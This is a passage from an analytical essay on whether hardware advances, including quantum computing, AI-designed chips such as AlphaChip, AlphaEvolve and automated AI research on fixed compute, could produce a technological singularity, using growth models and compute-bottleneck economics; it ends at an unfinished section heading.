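Some solvable problems would take longer than the age of the universe to solve. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Walsh (2016) argued from this against a singularity, because even exponential improvement in computers would not make the hardest problems practical to solve. Yampolskiy replied that such limits mostly apply to our current models of computation, and that quantum computers or some undiscovered form of hypercomputation would avoid them.

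This reply is mostly wrong about quantum computers. Many practical problems, such as drawing up a timetable that satisfies everyone, have answers that are easy to check but apparently hard to find. These problems belong to a class called NP. Nobody has proved that quantum computers can't solve the hardest problems in NP efficiently, but most experts think they can't. The best general quantum method known is still Grover's search.

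Suppose a problem of size n has 2^n candidate answers, and a machine has time for 2^60 steps. An ordinary computer can search all the candidates for problems up to size 60. A quantum computer running at the same speed could manage size 120. Each further doubling of speed adds 1 to the size the ordinary computer can handle and 2 to the size the quantum computer can handle. Even if both machines doubled their speed every year, the size they could handle would grow only linearly. Real quantum computers take steps far more slowly, so they would do worse than this.

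Walsh's argument is not decisive either. He acknowledges that complexity theory mostly concerns worst cases and that AI programs use approximate methods to get around them, though he thinks some problems resist even good approximations. Placing the components on a chip optimally is one of these hard problems, and engineers have improved chips for sixty years with layouts that are good but not optimal. A superintelligence would face the same limits, which would restrict what it could achieve but wouldn't prevent anyone from building it.

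### Minds that depend on quantum effects

In 1989 the physicist Roger Penrose argued that no algorithm can reproduce human understanding. He relied on Kurt Gödel's proof that any consistent set of rules for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Penrose thinks that mathematicians can still see that such statements are true, and that their minds must therefore do something other than follow rules. He and the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff later proposed that consciousness arises from quantum processes in microtubules, tiny tubes inside cells.

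The main objection is that the brain is warm and wet, which destroys superpositions very quickly. In 2000 the physicist Max Tegmark calculated that they would last at most about 10^-13 seconds, whereas a neuron takes about 10^-3 seconds to fire. Hameroff and two colleagues recalculated and got up to 10^-4 seconds, still too short by a factor of ten. Grabowska and Gunia cite Aaronson's observation that if brains were quantum computers, people might be expected to excel at tasks such as factoring, which they don't. Bostrom also found a quantum basis for thought implausible.

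Quantum Zeitgeist cites photosynthesis as proof that evolution exploits quantum effects. Many physicists believed this around 2010, but "Quantum biology revisited", a 2020 review by a large group of specialists, concluded that the relevant superpositions fade too fast to help plants move energy. Even if they did help, we would learn little from photosynthesis about how people think.

A more basic problem with using Penrose's theory to support quantum computers is that the process he proposes is supposed to be non-computable and to depend on a theory of gravity that nobody has found. A quantum computer follows known quantum mechanics, which an ordinary computer can simulate given enough time. So if Penrose is right, a quantum computer could not reproduce human understanding any more than a laptop could. IEET's *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* treats a possible quantum basis of intelligence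 as unlikely to be a serious obstacle. The language models of the 2020s support that judgement, since they do a wide range of mental work on ordinary chips.

### Why machine learning is hard to speed up

The most natural hope is that quantum computers would speed up machine learning, because training is mostly arithmetic on huge tables of numbers. In 2009 Aram Harrow, Avinatan Hassidim and Seth Lloyd published a quantum algorithm for systems of linear equations, which many machine learning methods have to solve. An ordinary computer needs at least N steps to solve for N unknowns, because it has to write down N answers. In favourable cases, the quantum algorithm's step count grows only with the logarithm of N.

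Aaronson explained the conditions in a 2015 article, "Read the fine print". The computer must load the data quickly into a superposition. The equations must have a structure that gates can reproduce easily, and their solution must not be too sensitive to small errors. The user must also accept a summary of the answer, because the full solution exists only as amplitudes.

Suppose the data consist of 2^40 (about 1.1 trillion) 16-bit numbers. In principle, they fit into the amplitudes of 40 qubits. But loading them takes about five hours at one gigabit per second, the rate that Hoefler and colleagues assumed for a future quantum computer. Because measurement destroys the superposition, every run requires another five hours of loading. If the answer also consists of 2^40 16-bit numbers, each run yields at most 40 bits of it, so reading all of it would take at least 440 billion runs, or about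 245 million years.

Training a large language model is a very poor fit for a quantum computer because it requires loading trillions of words of data and reading out billions of numbers at the end. A special quantum memory could speed up the loading, but it would need roughly as many components as there are numbers to store. An ordinary parallel computer with that many processors would also be extremely fast.

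Some of the claimed speed-ups disappeared because researchers found faster ordinary algorithms. In 2016 Iordanis Kerenidis and Anupam Prakash found a quantum algorithm for recommending products that was exponentially faster than any known ordinary one. Ewin Tang, an 18-year-old student of Aaronson's, set out to prove that no ordinary algorithm could match it, but in 2018 found one that nearly did. The quantum algorithm assumed a data structure from which a computer could quickly prepare superpositions. Tang noticed that the same structure lets an ordinary computer quickly sample entries at random, favouring the largest. A small sample is enough to make recommendations if customers' tastes follow a few common patterns.

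Tang and others then found similar replacements for several more quantum learning algorithms. These replacements work only on data with a few dominant patterns. On such data, they remove the exponential quantum advantage, though they can still be much slower than the quantum versions in practice.

Another approach imitates neural networks. Researchers build a quantum circuit with adjustable gates, measure its output and change the settings little by little to reduce the error. To do so, they have to know which way the error slopes as each setting changes. In 2018 Jarrod McClean and colleagues at Google showed that for large random circuits these slopes are almost zero and shrink exponentially as the number of qubits grows. If the average squared slope halves with each added qubit, detecting a typical slope on 50 qubits takes about 10^15 measurements. At 10,000 measurements a second, choosing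 the direction of a single adjustment would take more than 3,000 years.

Some circuits avoid the flat landscape because they have a simpler structure. Marco Cerezo and colleagues have since found evidence that the same structure often allows an ordinary computer to simulate the circuit, sometimes after a quantum computer has collected some initial data. The circuits that designers can train therefore often don't need a quantum computer to run them. The researchers didn't prove this for every circuit, and a clever starting point for training may help.

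### A fair contest on small problems

Many papers have reported that a quantum model beat an ordinary one, usually on a small dataset that the researchers chose themselves. In 2024 Joseph Bowles, Shahnawaz Ahmed and Maria Schuld tested such claims more systematically in *Better than classical?* They work for Xanadu, which builds quantum computers, so a positive result would have benefited their employer.

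They tested twelve popular quantum models on six kinds of task that involve sorting examples into two classes, such as telling apart two handwritten digits. From these tasks they made 160 datasets of varying size and difficulty. They simulated the quantum models on up to 18 qubits without hardware noise, tuned their settings carefully and compared them with standard non-quantum models that anyone can download.

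Overall, the ordinary models did better. Bowles and colleagues also tested the quantum models without entanglement, the links between qubits that make such models hard to simulate. The models often performed just as well, and sometimes better, so they mostly weren't using quantum effects to learn.

The benchmark can't exclude an advantage on larger problems, since nobody can simulate a general circuit of several hundred qubits. Ordinary neural networks also looked unimpressive when they were small, and improved when people scaled them up on hardware that was already cheap. But flat landscapes are a specific reason to expect quantum models to become harder to train as they grow.

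Grabowska and Gunia identify another limit in reinforcement learning, where a program improves by trial and error. Quantum methods can speed up its decisions quadratically, but the program still has to wait for the results of its actions. In 2023, Aaronson dismissed popular promises about optimisation and machine learning as "almost entirely wishful thinking". His assessment still holds up well for AI trained on text and images.

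### Where quantum computers do learn faster

Quantum computers have a proven advantage on some learning tasks. In 2021 Yunchao Liu, Srinivasan Arunachalam and Kristan Temme designed a task in which a program must classify seemingly random numbers by a hidden pattern. A quantum computer can find the pattern with Shor's algorithm, and the speed-up is exponential if, as most cryptographers believe, ordinary computers have no fast method for the underlying problem. But the researchers designed the pattern to suit that algorithm, and there is no sign that language or images contain similar patterns.

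The results are stronger when the data come from a quantum system. In 2025 a team led from the Technical University of Denmark used entangled light to learn the pattern of noise in an optical device. The researchers sent one of two entangled beams through the device and then measured both together. This took about 15 minutes, and they calculated that the same task would take 20 million years without entanglement. The advantage doesn't depend on unproven assumptions about which problems are hard, although it does assume that the noise is of a known general type. More efficient measurement of this kind could lead to better sensors, but it doesn't help with data on an ordinary computer.

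Google's researchers also reported in 2025 that they had trained a 68-qubit chip to generate strings of zeros and ones that ordinary computers apparently can't generate. They avoided flat landscapes by using a carefully chosen family of circuits. The patterns the chip learned came from circuits of the same kind, so the experiment shows that such training can work, but not that any practical problem needs it.

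The most interesting result for AI is theoretical. In *Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data* (2026), Haimeng Zhao, Alexander Zlokapa and colleagues prove that a small quantum computer can classify a huge stream of ordinary data, a task that would require exponentially more memory on an ordinary computer. The quantum computer uses each example to make a small change to its qubits, then discards the example. In numerical tests on film reviews and on gene activity in single cells, fewer than 60 logical qubits replaced an ordinary memory ten thousand to a million times larger.

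This avoids part of the loading problem, because the computer never has to store the dataset, but it still has to receive every example. The method saves memory, which is cheap, whereas AI developers mostly want more calculation per second. A laptop can already sort film reviews. The method would become important if somebody found a valuable stream of data too large to summarise in any ordinary memory.

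### Better materials through simulation

None of these objections applies to simulating molecules and materials. The input can be a short list of atoms and their positions, and the answer can be a single number, such as the energy of a reaction. A quantum computer could in principle help chemists find better catalysts, batteries or superconductors. It might also help engineers find better materials for ordinary chips, which would indirectly contribute to AI.

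Aaronson considers faster progress in biochemistry and superconductors plausible but "very far from guaranteed", because a quantum computer has to beat the best methods ordinary computers can use on the same problem. The standard example of such a problem comes from bacteria that turn nitrogen from the air into ammonia at ordinary temperatures, while fertiliser factories need great heat and pressure. The bacteria rely on a cluster of iron, molybdenum and sulphur atoms whose electrons are very hard to simulate. In 2021 Joonho Lee and colleagues estimated that a quantum computer with four million physical qubits could calculate the lowest energy of a standard model of the cluster in under four days. Later designs need far fewer qubits.

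In January 2026 a group led by the chemist Garnet Chan reported that ordinary computers had reached the required accuracy on such a model. This removes the best-known example of a useful calculation that supposedly needed a quantum computer, though it doesn't explain how the bacteria make ammonia, and other states of the cluster may be harder. In 2023 Chan and others had looked for evidence of an exponential quantum advantage across chemistry and had not found it. Quantum computers look more promising for simulating how a system of many particles changes over time, as the recent experiments by Google and IBM did.

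A successful simulation would be only the first step toward a new chip material. Chemists would then have to make it, engineers to produce it without defects, and chipmakers to adopt it. Intel replaced the silicon dioxide insulation in its transistors with a hafnium compound in 2007, after about a decade of industrial research.

Suppose developing a material takes fifteen years, three of which go into calculation and choosing candidates (both figures are invented). A quantum computer that did this part instantly would cut the total to twelve years, making development 1.25 times as fast. A more powerful quantum computer would save no more time. For singular growth, each turn of the loop would have to take much less time than the one before, and better simulation alone can't do that. It could still make each turn more valuable if it led to materials that chemists would never have tried.

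Quantum Zeitgeist cites Google DeepMind's program GNoME as part of the loop between AI and quantum computing. GNoME identified 381,000 new crystals more stable than previously known combinations, but it ran on ordinary chips, so it is better evidence that AI can speed up the search for materials without a quantum computer. A more promising combination would use a quantum computer for a small number of very accurate calculations and then train ordinary AI on the results. The quantum computer's slow output would matter less because it would need to produce little data.

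### AI that improves quantum computers

The other half of the loop, in which AI improves quantum computers, already works on a small scale. Google DeepMind trained a neural network called AlphaQubit as a decoder, the program that works out the corrections in quantum error correction. In 2024 it made about 30 percent fewer errors than a widely used fast decoder and 6 percent fewer than a very accurate but slow one. But AlphaQubit was too slow for a superconducting chip, which produces new measurements every millionth of a second. A successor described in late 2025 can keep up, at least for codes up to distance 11.

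Willow's error rate was 0.143 percent with a neural network decoder and 0.171 percent with a conventional one. Extrapolating from these results suggests that reaching one error in a million cycles would take about 1,450 physical qubits with the neural network and 1,680 with the conventional decoder. Saving 13 percent of the qubits is worthwhile, but it is much less than the transformation McCarthy has in mind when he calls AI vital to making quantum computers practical.

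AI may contribute more by designing better error-correcting codes, shorter circuits and more stable qubits, which would bring useful quantum computers closer. That would not by itself improve AI, because the loop described in Quantum Zeitgeist also needs quantum computers to train more powerful models, and the problems of loading data and reading out answers remain. For now, quantum computers could more plausibly help AI by leading to a better material for ordinary chips, which would reach AI developers only after years of work in laboratories and factories.

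## Chips designed by AI, and faster computers that help to build faster computers

AI could also improve its own hardware without any new kind of computer, and this is the most direct route from better hardware to a singularity. Engineers already use each generation of chips to design the next. If AI programs took over the design work, they would run faster on each new generation and so finish designing the next one sooner.

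### How the loop reaches infinity

Suppose AI programs as able as human engineers design all new chips and run on the newest ones, and that doubling a chip's speed takes two years of work. After the first two years the programs think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that takes six months. The intervals of 2, 1, ½, ¼ years and so on add up to four years, at which point the speed is infinite.

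Chalmers calls this a "speed explosion" and points out that it doesn't require the programs to get cleverer. If each new machine were also 10 percent more intelligent, intelligence would pass every finite level within the same four years. Yudkowsky published a short version of the argument in 1996, but he later marked the article obsolete and stopped defending forecasts based on hardware trends.

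The original model is less neat. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, assumed that the cost of computing halves every four years and that people spend money on more and more artificial researchers. He used two equations:

dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

Here c is the number of computer scientists, human and artificial, as a multiple of the original human community, x is the computing power that a dollar buys, and R is the yearly spending on artificial researchers. Both c and x start at 1. In the first equation, c grows at a rate of R times x. In the second, the percentage growth rate of x is proportional to c. Solomonoff set A at 0.173, so that a community of the original size doubles x every four years and one twice as large doubles it every two years.

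If R is 1, meaning that a year's spending at the starting price buys as much research capacity as the whole human community has, growth reaches infinity after about 4.6 years. With a tenth of the spending it takes 11 years, and with a hundredth about 21.5. Spending a hundredth as much makes the wait less than five times as long because most of the growth comes from cheaper computing.

Solomonoff guessed that 10,000 machines with the computing power of a human brain would cost $100 million by about 2025. If $10 million a year were spent after that, and the right software existed, his equations would reach infinity eleven years later. He took this as a sign that the equations break down, but he thought the research community would very likely grow at least a hundredfold in those eleven years.

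Even this cautious version becomes unrealistic well before the community has grown a hundredfold. At that size, his second equation implies that the cost of computing would halve every two weeks, but an advanced chip takes about three months just to pass through the factory.

In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (1999) asked how strong the feedback between knowledge and computer speed must be to produce a singularity. He first assumed that each new piece of knowledge multiplies the speed of computers, and that computers produce knowledge at a rate proportional to their speed. These assumptions lead to a singularity, but he thought the first was too optimistic, since new inventions often make old ones obsolete. If speed rises only in proportion to knowledge, growth is exponential and there is no singularity. But if the number of computers also rises in proportion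 to knowledge, total computing power grows as the square of knowledge, which again leads to a singularity.

A small change to a growth equation can determine whether it produces a singularity. In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (2003) looked at growth in which the speed of progress is x(1 + log x). This growth stays finite at every date, as does growth at a speed of A log A, but squaring the part in brackets produces a singularity.

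### Why the length of a turn matters

These equations treat improvement as continuous, but a better chip design has no effect until someone makes the chip. Ord therefore models the loop as a series of separate turns, with capability rising only at the end of each turn. He proves that growth is singular if and only if all the turns together take a finite amount of time and their gains add up without limit.

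If a turn can never take less than some minimum time, only finitely many turns fit into any period. Each turn adds a finite amount, so capability is finite at every date, however large the gains are. Ord gives two extreme examples. In the first, the nth turn takes 1/n of a year and multiplies capability by 2^A, where A is its current level. Growth is extremely fast, but capability never becomes infinite at a finite date, because 1 + ½ + ⅓ + ... has no finite total. In the second, the nth turn takes 1/n^1.01 of a year and adds only 1/n to capability. Capability reaches infinity after about a century, because the slightly shorter turns add up to a finite time.

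Ord credits Moravec with noticing that Solomonoff's loop can reach a singularity without exponential improvement. If the first turn takes two years and the nth generation of chips is n² times as fast as the first, infinitely many turns take about 3.3 years in total. If the nth generation is only n times as fast, the total time grows without limit.

The doubling time can keep falling while the generation time, the length of each turn, stays the same. Suppose every turn takes a year, and capability grows by a factor of 2 in the first turn, 4 in the second and 16 in the third. The doubling time falls from twelve months to six and then to three, but because each turn still takes a year, capability remains finite at every future date. Records of chips or supercomputers with ever shorter doubling times would therefore be evidence of faster than exponential growth, but not that capability will become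 infinite in a finite time.

A minimum of three months for each doubling changes the four-year example like this:

| Years elapsed | Speed with no minimum | Speed with a three-month minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 3.5 | 8 | 8 |
| 3.75 | 16 | 16 |
| 4 | infinite | 32 |
| 5 | – | 512 |
| 6 | – | 8,192 |

Once the doubling time reaches its minimum, speed grows 16-fold a year, which is ordinary exponential growth. At the long-run rate of 1.5 times a year, hardware takes almost seven years to improve that much. People living through such growth might well feel that they could no longer foresee or control its results, so a minimum generation time rules out a mathematical singularity but not a technological one. Whether the minimum is three months or three years matters a great deal for the technological singularity.

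According to Ord, the loops through which AI can improve itself vary widely in length. An AI agent can improve its own scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, in seconds. Designing a better way to train the next model takes months, and designing a successor to extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which prints the finest circuits on today's chips, takes decades. The short loops improve only a small part of what makes AI better at research, so Ord expects their gains to run out quickly if nothing else changes. Most loops that involve new hardware are at the slow end of the range.

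### AlphaChip and the dispute over its layouts

A weak form of the hardware loop has existed for decades, because engineers need computers to design modern chips. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky asks how much Moore's law would slow down if Intel's engineers had to use computers ten years older, and how much it would speed up with computers from ten years in the future. Better computers would surely help, but the engineers would still think at the same speed. The loop becomes much stronger only if machines also take over the engineers' thinking.

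Google's AlphaChip uses AI for one step of chip design. A chip contains large blocks called macros, many of them memory, among millions of much smaller logic cells. Where the macros go affects the length of the wires, and so the chip's speed and power use. AlphaChip is a neural network that places the macros one at a time on a grid. Other software then places the small cells and scores the layout for wire length, density and congestion. Over many attempts, the network learns to place macros so that the layout scores better.

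Google claimed in *Nature* in 2021 that AlphaChip, its AI method for designing chip layouts, could match or beat human layouts in under six hours. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, who helped to create AlphaChip, report in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024) that Google used 10 of AlphaChip's layouts in the TPU v5e, 15 in the TPU v5p and 25 in Trillium, three of its own AI chips. They also say that AlphaChip's lead over human experts grew with each chip. Google trains its AI models on TPUs, so this is a case of AI helping to design the hardware that AI runs on.

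Other chip designers doubted that AlphaChip was better than existing tools. Chung-Kuan Cheng, Andrew Kahng and their group at the University of California, San Diego, tested it in 2023 and got worse results than Google had. Igor Markov, an engineer at the design-software company Synopsys, alleged that the *Nature* paper had serious flaws. Goldie and colleagues replied that the San Diego group had not first trained AlphaChip on earlier chips. They compared this to testing a Go program that has never seen a game. They said the group had also used about a twentieth as many processes to collect training data, stopped the training too early and tested the method on old types of chip. *Nature* investigated the criticisms and upheld the paper in 2024.

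The San Diego group then reran the tests in a way that met most of these objections. In *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023), which they have since extended, Cheng, Kahng and colleagues used the trained network that Google had released, with ten times as many data-collecting processes as before and twice the recommended amount of training. They also included some newer types of chip. They compared AlphaChip with simulated annealing, a decades-old method that makes random changes to a layout and mostly keeps the ones that help. Simulated annealing got better scores in six of nine cases, although AlphaChip's layouts had better timing in six. On the larger designs, human experts beat AlphaChip in five of six cases.

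The differences in time and computing were large. These are the results for one processor design, with a graphics processor counted as ten ordinary ones:

| Method | Time taken | Processor-hours | Total wire length |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, trained on earlier chips | 64 hours | 21,507 | 33.2 m |
| Simulated annealing | 11 hours | 896 | 28.9 m |
| Commercial tool from Cadence | 20 minutes | 2.6 | 23.1 m |
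| Human experts | under 12 hours | – | 25.9 m |

AlphaChip took 64 hours partly because it ran on slower equipment than Google recommends. Cheng and colleagues estimate that the recommended setup would be about 2.6 times as fast, which still leaves about 25 hours. Google had also reported that on a processor called Ariane, a network with earlier training needed 6 hours to reach a quality that an untrained one took 48 hours to approach. Cheng and colleagues found that both took about equally long on their versions of Ariane. Earlier training did help on a much larger design, where the untrained network failed completely.

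Neither side has settled the matter. Cheng and colleagues published their tests so that others can repeat them, but they could not test AlphaChip on the secret TPU designs that Google built it for. Google says AlphaChip clearly beat two leading commercial tools in a blind internal comparison in 2020, but the tools' licences forbid it to publish the results. As of November 2025, Cheng and colleagues knew of no published study by outsiders reproducing the *Nature* results. Google's repeated use of AlphaChip is good evidence that the layouts are at least adequate, because Google is unlikely to accept bad ones in chips on which it spends billions, but it is much weaker evidence that they are "superhuman", as Goldie and colleagues call them.

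The dates of Google's chips are more directly relevant to a singularity. Google sent the v5e design to the manufacturer in August 2020, the v5p in September 2021 and Trillium in October 2022. Both gaps are thirteen months, even though AlphaChip laid out more of each new chip. Cloud customers got the v5e in August 2023, the v5p in December 2023 and full access to Trillium in December 2024, two to three years after Google sent off each design, though Google may have used the chips itself before then. Two gaps are too few to establish a trend, but these dates give no sign that the time between generations is shrinking.

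Work from 2026 also suggests that researchers outside Google still regard human layouts as the standard to reach. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) attributes AlphaChip's slow learning to the fact that it gets no reward until it has placed all the macros. The paper proposes that a program should instead infer what makes a layout good by studying experts' layouts. Engineers weigh factors such as power delivery and electrical behaviour that a simple formula leaves out. Cheng and colleagues had found the same weakness in AlphaChip's score, which was only loosely related to the finished chip's power use and hardly related to its timing. Learning from experts could fix that, but it may also make it harder for a program to far surpass them.

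In 2025, Goldie and Mirhoseini founded Ricursive Intelligence, a company that aims to use AI to design the chips that better AI will run on.

### AlphaEvolve's small but measured gains

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, uses language models to improve computer programs. The models generate changes to a program, an automatic test scores each new version, and the best versions become the starting points for more changes. The method works only where a computer can check the result, but chip design and the software that runs on chips have many such problems.

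DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve found a better way to distribute jobs among Google's computers, which recovered 0.7 percent of the company's worldwide computing resources. AlphaEvolve made software for multiplying large tables of numbers 23 percent faster, which cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1 percent. It also removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in a forthcoming TPU. DeepMind acknowledged that ordinary design software independently found the same saving at a later stage, so the change probably didn't improve the chip, though it does show what AlphaEvolve can do.

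Hardware that improves 1.5 times a year gets 1 percent better every nine days. The savings in training time and computing resources therefore equal about two weeks of normal hardware progress. They are worth a lot of money to a company of Google's size, but make little difference to the date of a singularity.

A gain of this kind can also drive a loop only if it repeats. *Sustained Strong Recursion* compares a one-off improvement to buying a single bond, which pays interest but doesn't increase in value with future earnings. AlphaEvolve would produce explosive growth only if each faster model led to further savings at least as large, but engineers have already heavily optimised much of this software.

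The time that AlphaEvolve saved is more promising for the loop. DeepMind said that optimising this kind of software had taken expert engineers months and now took days of automated experiments. Such searches should also get much cheaper. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the cost of a fixed AI task will fall at least fourfold a year if present trends continue. At that rate, a search that costs $1 million today would cost about one dollar in ten years, so companies could afford to try far more designs.

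### Every doubling needs more researchers

The four-year example assumes that each doubling takes the same amount of work. In 1999 Hal Finney, quoted in the mailing-list message *Re: Hans Moravec*, objected that knowledge was unlikely to keep growing in proportion to computing power, because returns would diminish. Someone replying to him complained that such models ignored fifty years of economic research on growth.

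Economists have since measured how far the returns on chip research have diminished. In "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (2020), Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues estimated the research effort behind Moore's law by dividing companies' research spending by the wages of skilled workers. By 2014, doubling the number of transistors on a chip took about 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Transistor counts kept doubling roughly every two years only because the industry increased its research effort by about 7 percent a year.

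The need for more researchers slows the loop but doesn't stop it. At 7 percent a year, each two-year doubling of chip speed takes about 14 percent more researchers than the one before, but in the four-year example each doubling also doubles the amount of research the AI programs can do. Each doubling therefore takes 57 percent as long as the previous one, instead of 50 percent, and growth reaches infinity after 4.7 years instead of 4. If the researchers also duplicate one another's work, so that twice as many of them make progress only 1.4 times as fast, growth reaches infinity after about eight years.

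If AI could replace chip researchers, the need for more and more researchers would slow the loop in which faster computers help to build faster computers, but wouldn't stop it. The industry took more than forty years to increase its research effort eighteenfold, partly because people need many years of education. A company with a program that could do the work would only have to run more copies of it.

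But chip research also needs equipment, materials and test chips, which an AI program can't replace. The spending that Bloom and his colleagues converted into researchers paid for these too. Ord notes that Moore's law has required growing amounts of capital as well as labour. A leading chip factory now costs around $20 billion, and engineers must test new manufacturing methods on real machines. Unlimited AI labour could help them choose better experiments, but the chemistry and machinery would still limit how fast each one could run.

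### From design to working chip

In most hardware loops, each cycle takes at least as long as getting from a design to a working chip. The table gives an illustrative schedule, in round numbers, for a new AI chip that uses an existing manufacturing process. Real projects vary widely.

| Step | Time | Can AI shorten it? |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the overall design | 6 months | Yes, by comparing more options in simulation |
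| Writing the logic and checking it for errors | 12 months | Yes, probably by a lot |
| Placing and wiring the parts | 6 months | Yes, as AlphaChip is meant to do |
| Making the first chips | 4 months | Hardly |
| Packaging, testing and correcting them | 6 months | Partly, by finding faults sooner |
| Mass production and installation | 6 months | Hardly |

AI could save the most time in writing and checking the chip's logic. Engineers spend much of a project running simulations to find errors, because a serious error in the finished chip can add several months for another round at the factory. In a 2024 survey by Wilson Research Group for Siemens, only 14 percent of projects produced a good enough chip on the first attempt. An AI program that caught most errors in advance could therefore save factory time as well as design time, even though it can't make the factory work faster.

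Chip factories are slow for physical reasons. An advanced chip has dozens of layers and takes more than a thousand steps to make. The layers must be built in order, and more computing power can't make each one form much faster. Testing also takes time. In one standard test of long-term reliability, engineers run chips at high temperature for 1,000 hours, or about six weeks.

On the schedule above, a turn takes 40 months. If AI did the first three steps instantly, a turn would still take 16 months. With a doubling in each turn, growth would rise from 1.2 times a year to 1.7, only a little above the long-run rate of 1.5. If AI designs brought a tenfold gain in each 16-month turn, growth would be 5.6 times a year, which would be extraordinary but still exponential.

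Companies release chips more often than every 40 months because they work on several generations at once. Nvidia, for example, aims for new AI chips every year. Overlapping the generations lets companies sell improvements sooner, but it doesn't shorten the feedback loop, because a new chip can speed up only the design work left unfinished when it arrives.

Tenfold gains also couldn't continue for long with the same manufacturing process. Rearranging the same transistors can save a lot of wasted work, as graphics processors did for neural networks, but each redesign leaves less to save. Engineers then need better transistors, and the loop slows down. Researchers began experimenting with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography in the 1980s, and chipmakers first used it in mass production in 2019. Even a new factory for an existing process takes years. The Taiwanese company TSMC started building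 one in Arizona in 2021 and began mass production there in late 2024.

AI could shorten these projects by designing better machines and choosing better experiments, and robots might one day build the factories faster. But cutting the projects from years or decades to a few months would take an enormous change. AlphaEvolve's faster software could run on Google's existing chips almost immediately. So for now, a loop in which each cycle takes much less than a year would have to improve mainly software.

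## AI research automated on a fixed stock of chips

A company can improve its software without waiting for new chips. For this reason, many people who expect an intelligence explosion soon think it would happen on chips that already exist. AI programs would improve the algorithms for training and running AI, the same chips would then run more and better programs, and those programs would improve the algorithms again. On this view, the explosion would need no further progress in hardware, although AI needed decades of it to get this far.

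*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) makes the most prominent case for taking this seriously. The group includes Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, and senior figures from OpenAI and Anthropic. They define an intelligence explosion as AI compressing years of its own progress into months or less, which doesn't require anything to become infinite.

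By one estimate, once AI matches expert researchers at today's running costs, a single leading developer could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. Such companies now employ thousands. Even in this scenario, the size of the AI workforce depends on chips the company has already bought.

### The return on research

In Ord's version of Jones's model, growth on a fixed stock of chips is singular if λ, the benefit of extra researchers, is larger than β, the rate at which ideas get harder to find.

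Researchers usually estimate the ratio λ/β, called the return to research. It is roughly the number of times software efficiency doubles each time total research doubles. With a return of 1.26, doubling total research makes software 2.4 times as efficient, so the same chips can run 2.4 times as many AI researchers. The next doubling takes twice as much research, but the larger workforce finishes it in 84 percent of the time the previous doubling took. If the return is below 1, the workforce grows more slowly than the amount of research required, so each doubling takes longer than the one before.

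*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects estimates from the history of three kinds of software. The last two columns of the table show what each estimate would imply if AI did all the research, the AI researchers never duplicated one another's work and the first doubling took a year.

| Software | Estimated return | Time for the second doubling | Growth reaches infinity after |
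|---|---|---|---|
| Chess programs | 0.83 | 13.5 months | never |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 10 months | 6 years |
| Language models | 1.89 | 6.5 months | 2.2 years |

The estimates are highly uncertain. The range for computer vision, 0.73 to 2.09, includes values below and above 1, so either outcome is possible. Only the range for language models, 1.07 to 3.21, lies wholly above 1. Using central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9, Chan and colleagues calculate that full automation would make AI progress ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

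That calculation assumes that the return stays high and that nothing else slows progress. Chan and colleagues list several possible obstacles. Some research tasks may be hard to automate, and the supply of text from the internet will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the present pace. Each round of software improvement also takes time, because a large training run can last three months or more, although developers can shorten the cycle by improving an existing model instead of training a new one. The most important obstacle for hardware is that researchers need chips to test their ideas.

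### The compute bottleneck

Testing whether a change makes training more efficient requires training one model with the change and another without it. A million AI researchers would have far more ideas to test than a thousand human ones, but on a fixed stock of chips they could not run more experiments of the same size. Researchers call this limit the compute bottleneck.

How much a fixed stock of chips limits AI research depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily research labour can replace compute. If σ is zero, research needs the two in fixed proportions, like pilots and aeroplanes, and extra researchers are useless without extra chips. If σ is high, extra researchers can make up for a shortage of chips by choosing and designing experiments more carefully.

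Economists often combine two inputs in the following way, here with equal weights:

F = (½E^((σ−1)/σ) + ½L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

F is the effective research effort, E is the compute available for experiments and L is the research labour. E and L both start at 1. When σ is 1, the formula becomes F = √(EL). The table shows how much faster progress gets when labour grows and compute stays fixed, assuming progress is proportional to F.

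| Research labour | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times | 4.3 times |
| 100 times | 2.0 times | 10 times | 30 times |
| 10,000 times | 2.0 times | 100 times | 2,550 times |

With an elasticity of 0.5, even an unlimited number of AI researchers could only double the speed of progress without more chips. If a company with 100 times the labour also doubled its compute for experiments, progress would speed up by another 98 percent at an elasticity of 0.5, by 41 percent at 1 and by only 8 percent at 2. When the elasticity is low, the company has to buy more chips to keep speeding up, so slow chip production limits the speed of AI research.

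In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) derive the conditions for singular growth at different elasticities. If the elasticity is above 1, λ must be larger than β, just as it must without a bottleneck. If it is exactly 1 and the weights are equal, λ must be more than twice β. If it is below 1, β would have to be negative, meaning that each discovery makes the next one easier. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible, because human researchers could then have produced an explosion without AI.

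Research could still accelerate greatly with an elasticity below 1. With equal weights, unlimited labour can speed up research by at most a factor of 2^(σ/(1−σ)), which is 2 at an elasticity of 0.5, 16 at 0.8 and 512 at 0.9. A laboratory that made progress 16 times as fast would do more than a year's work each month, which would meet Chan and colleagues' definition of an intelligence explosion. Whether the elasticity is above or below 1 therefore matters less for a technological singularity than for a mathematical one.

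### One dataset, two opposite answers

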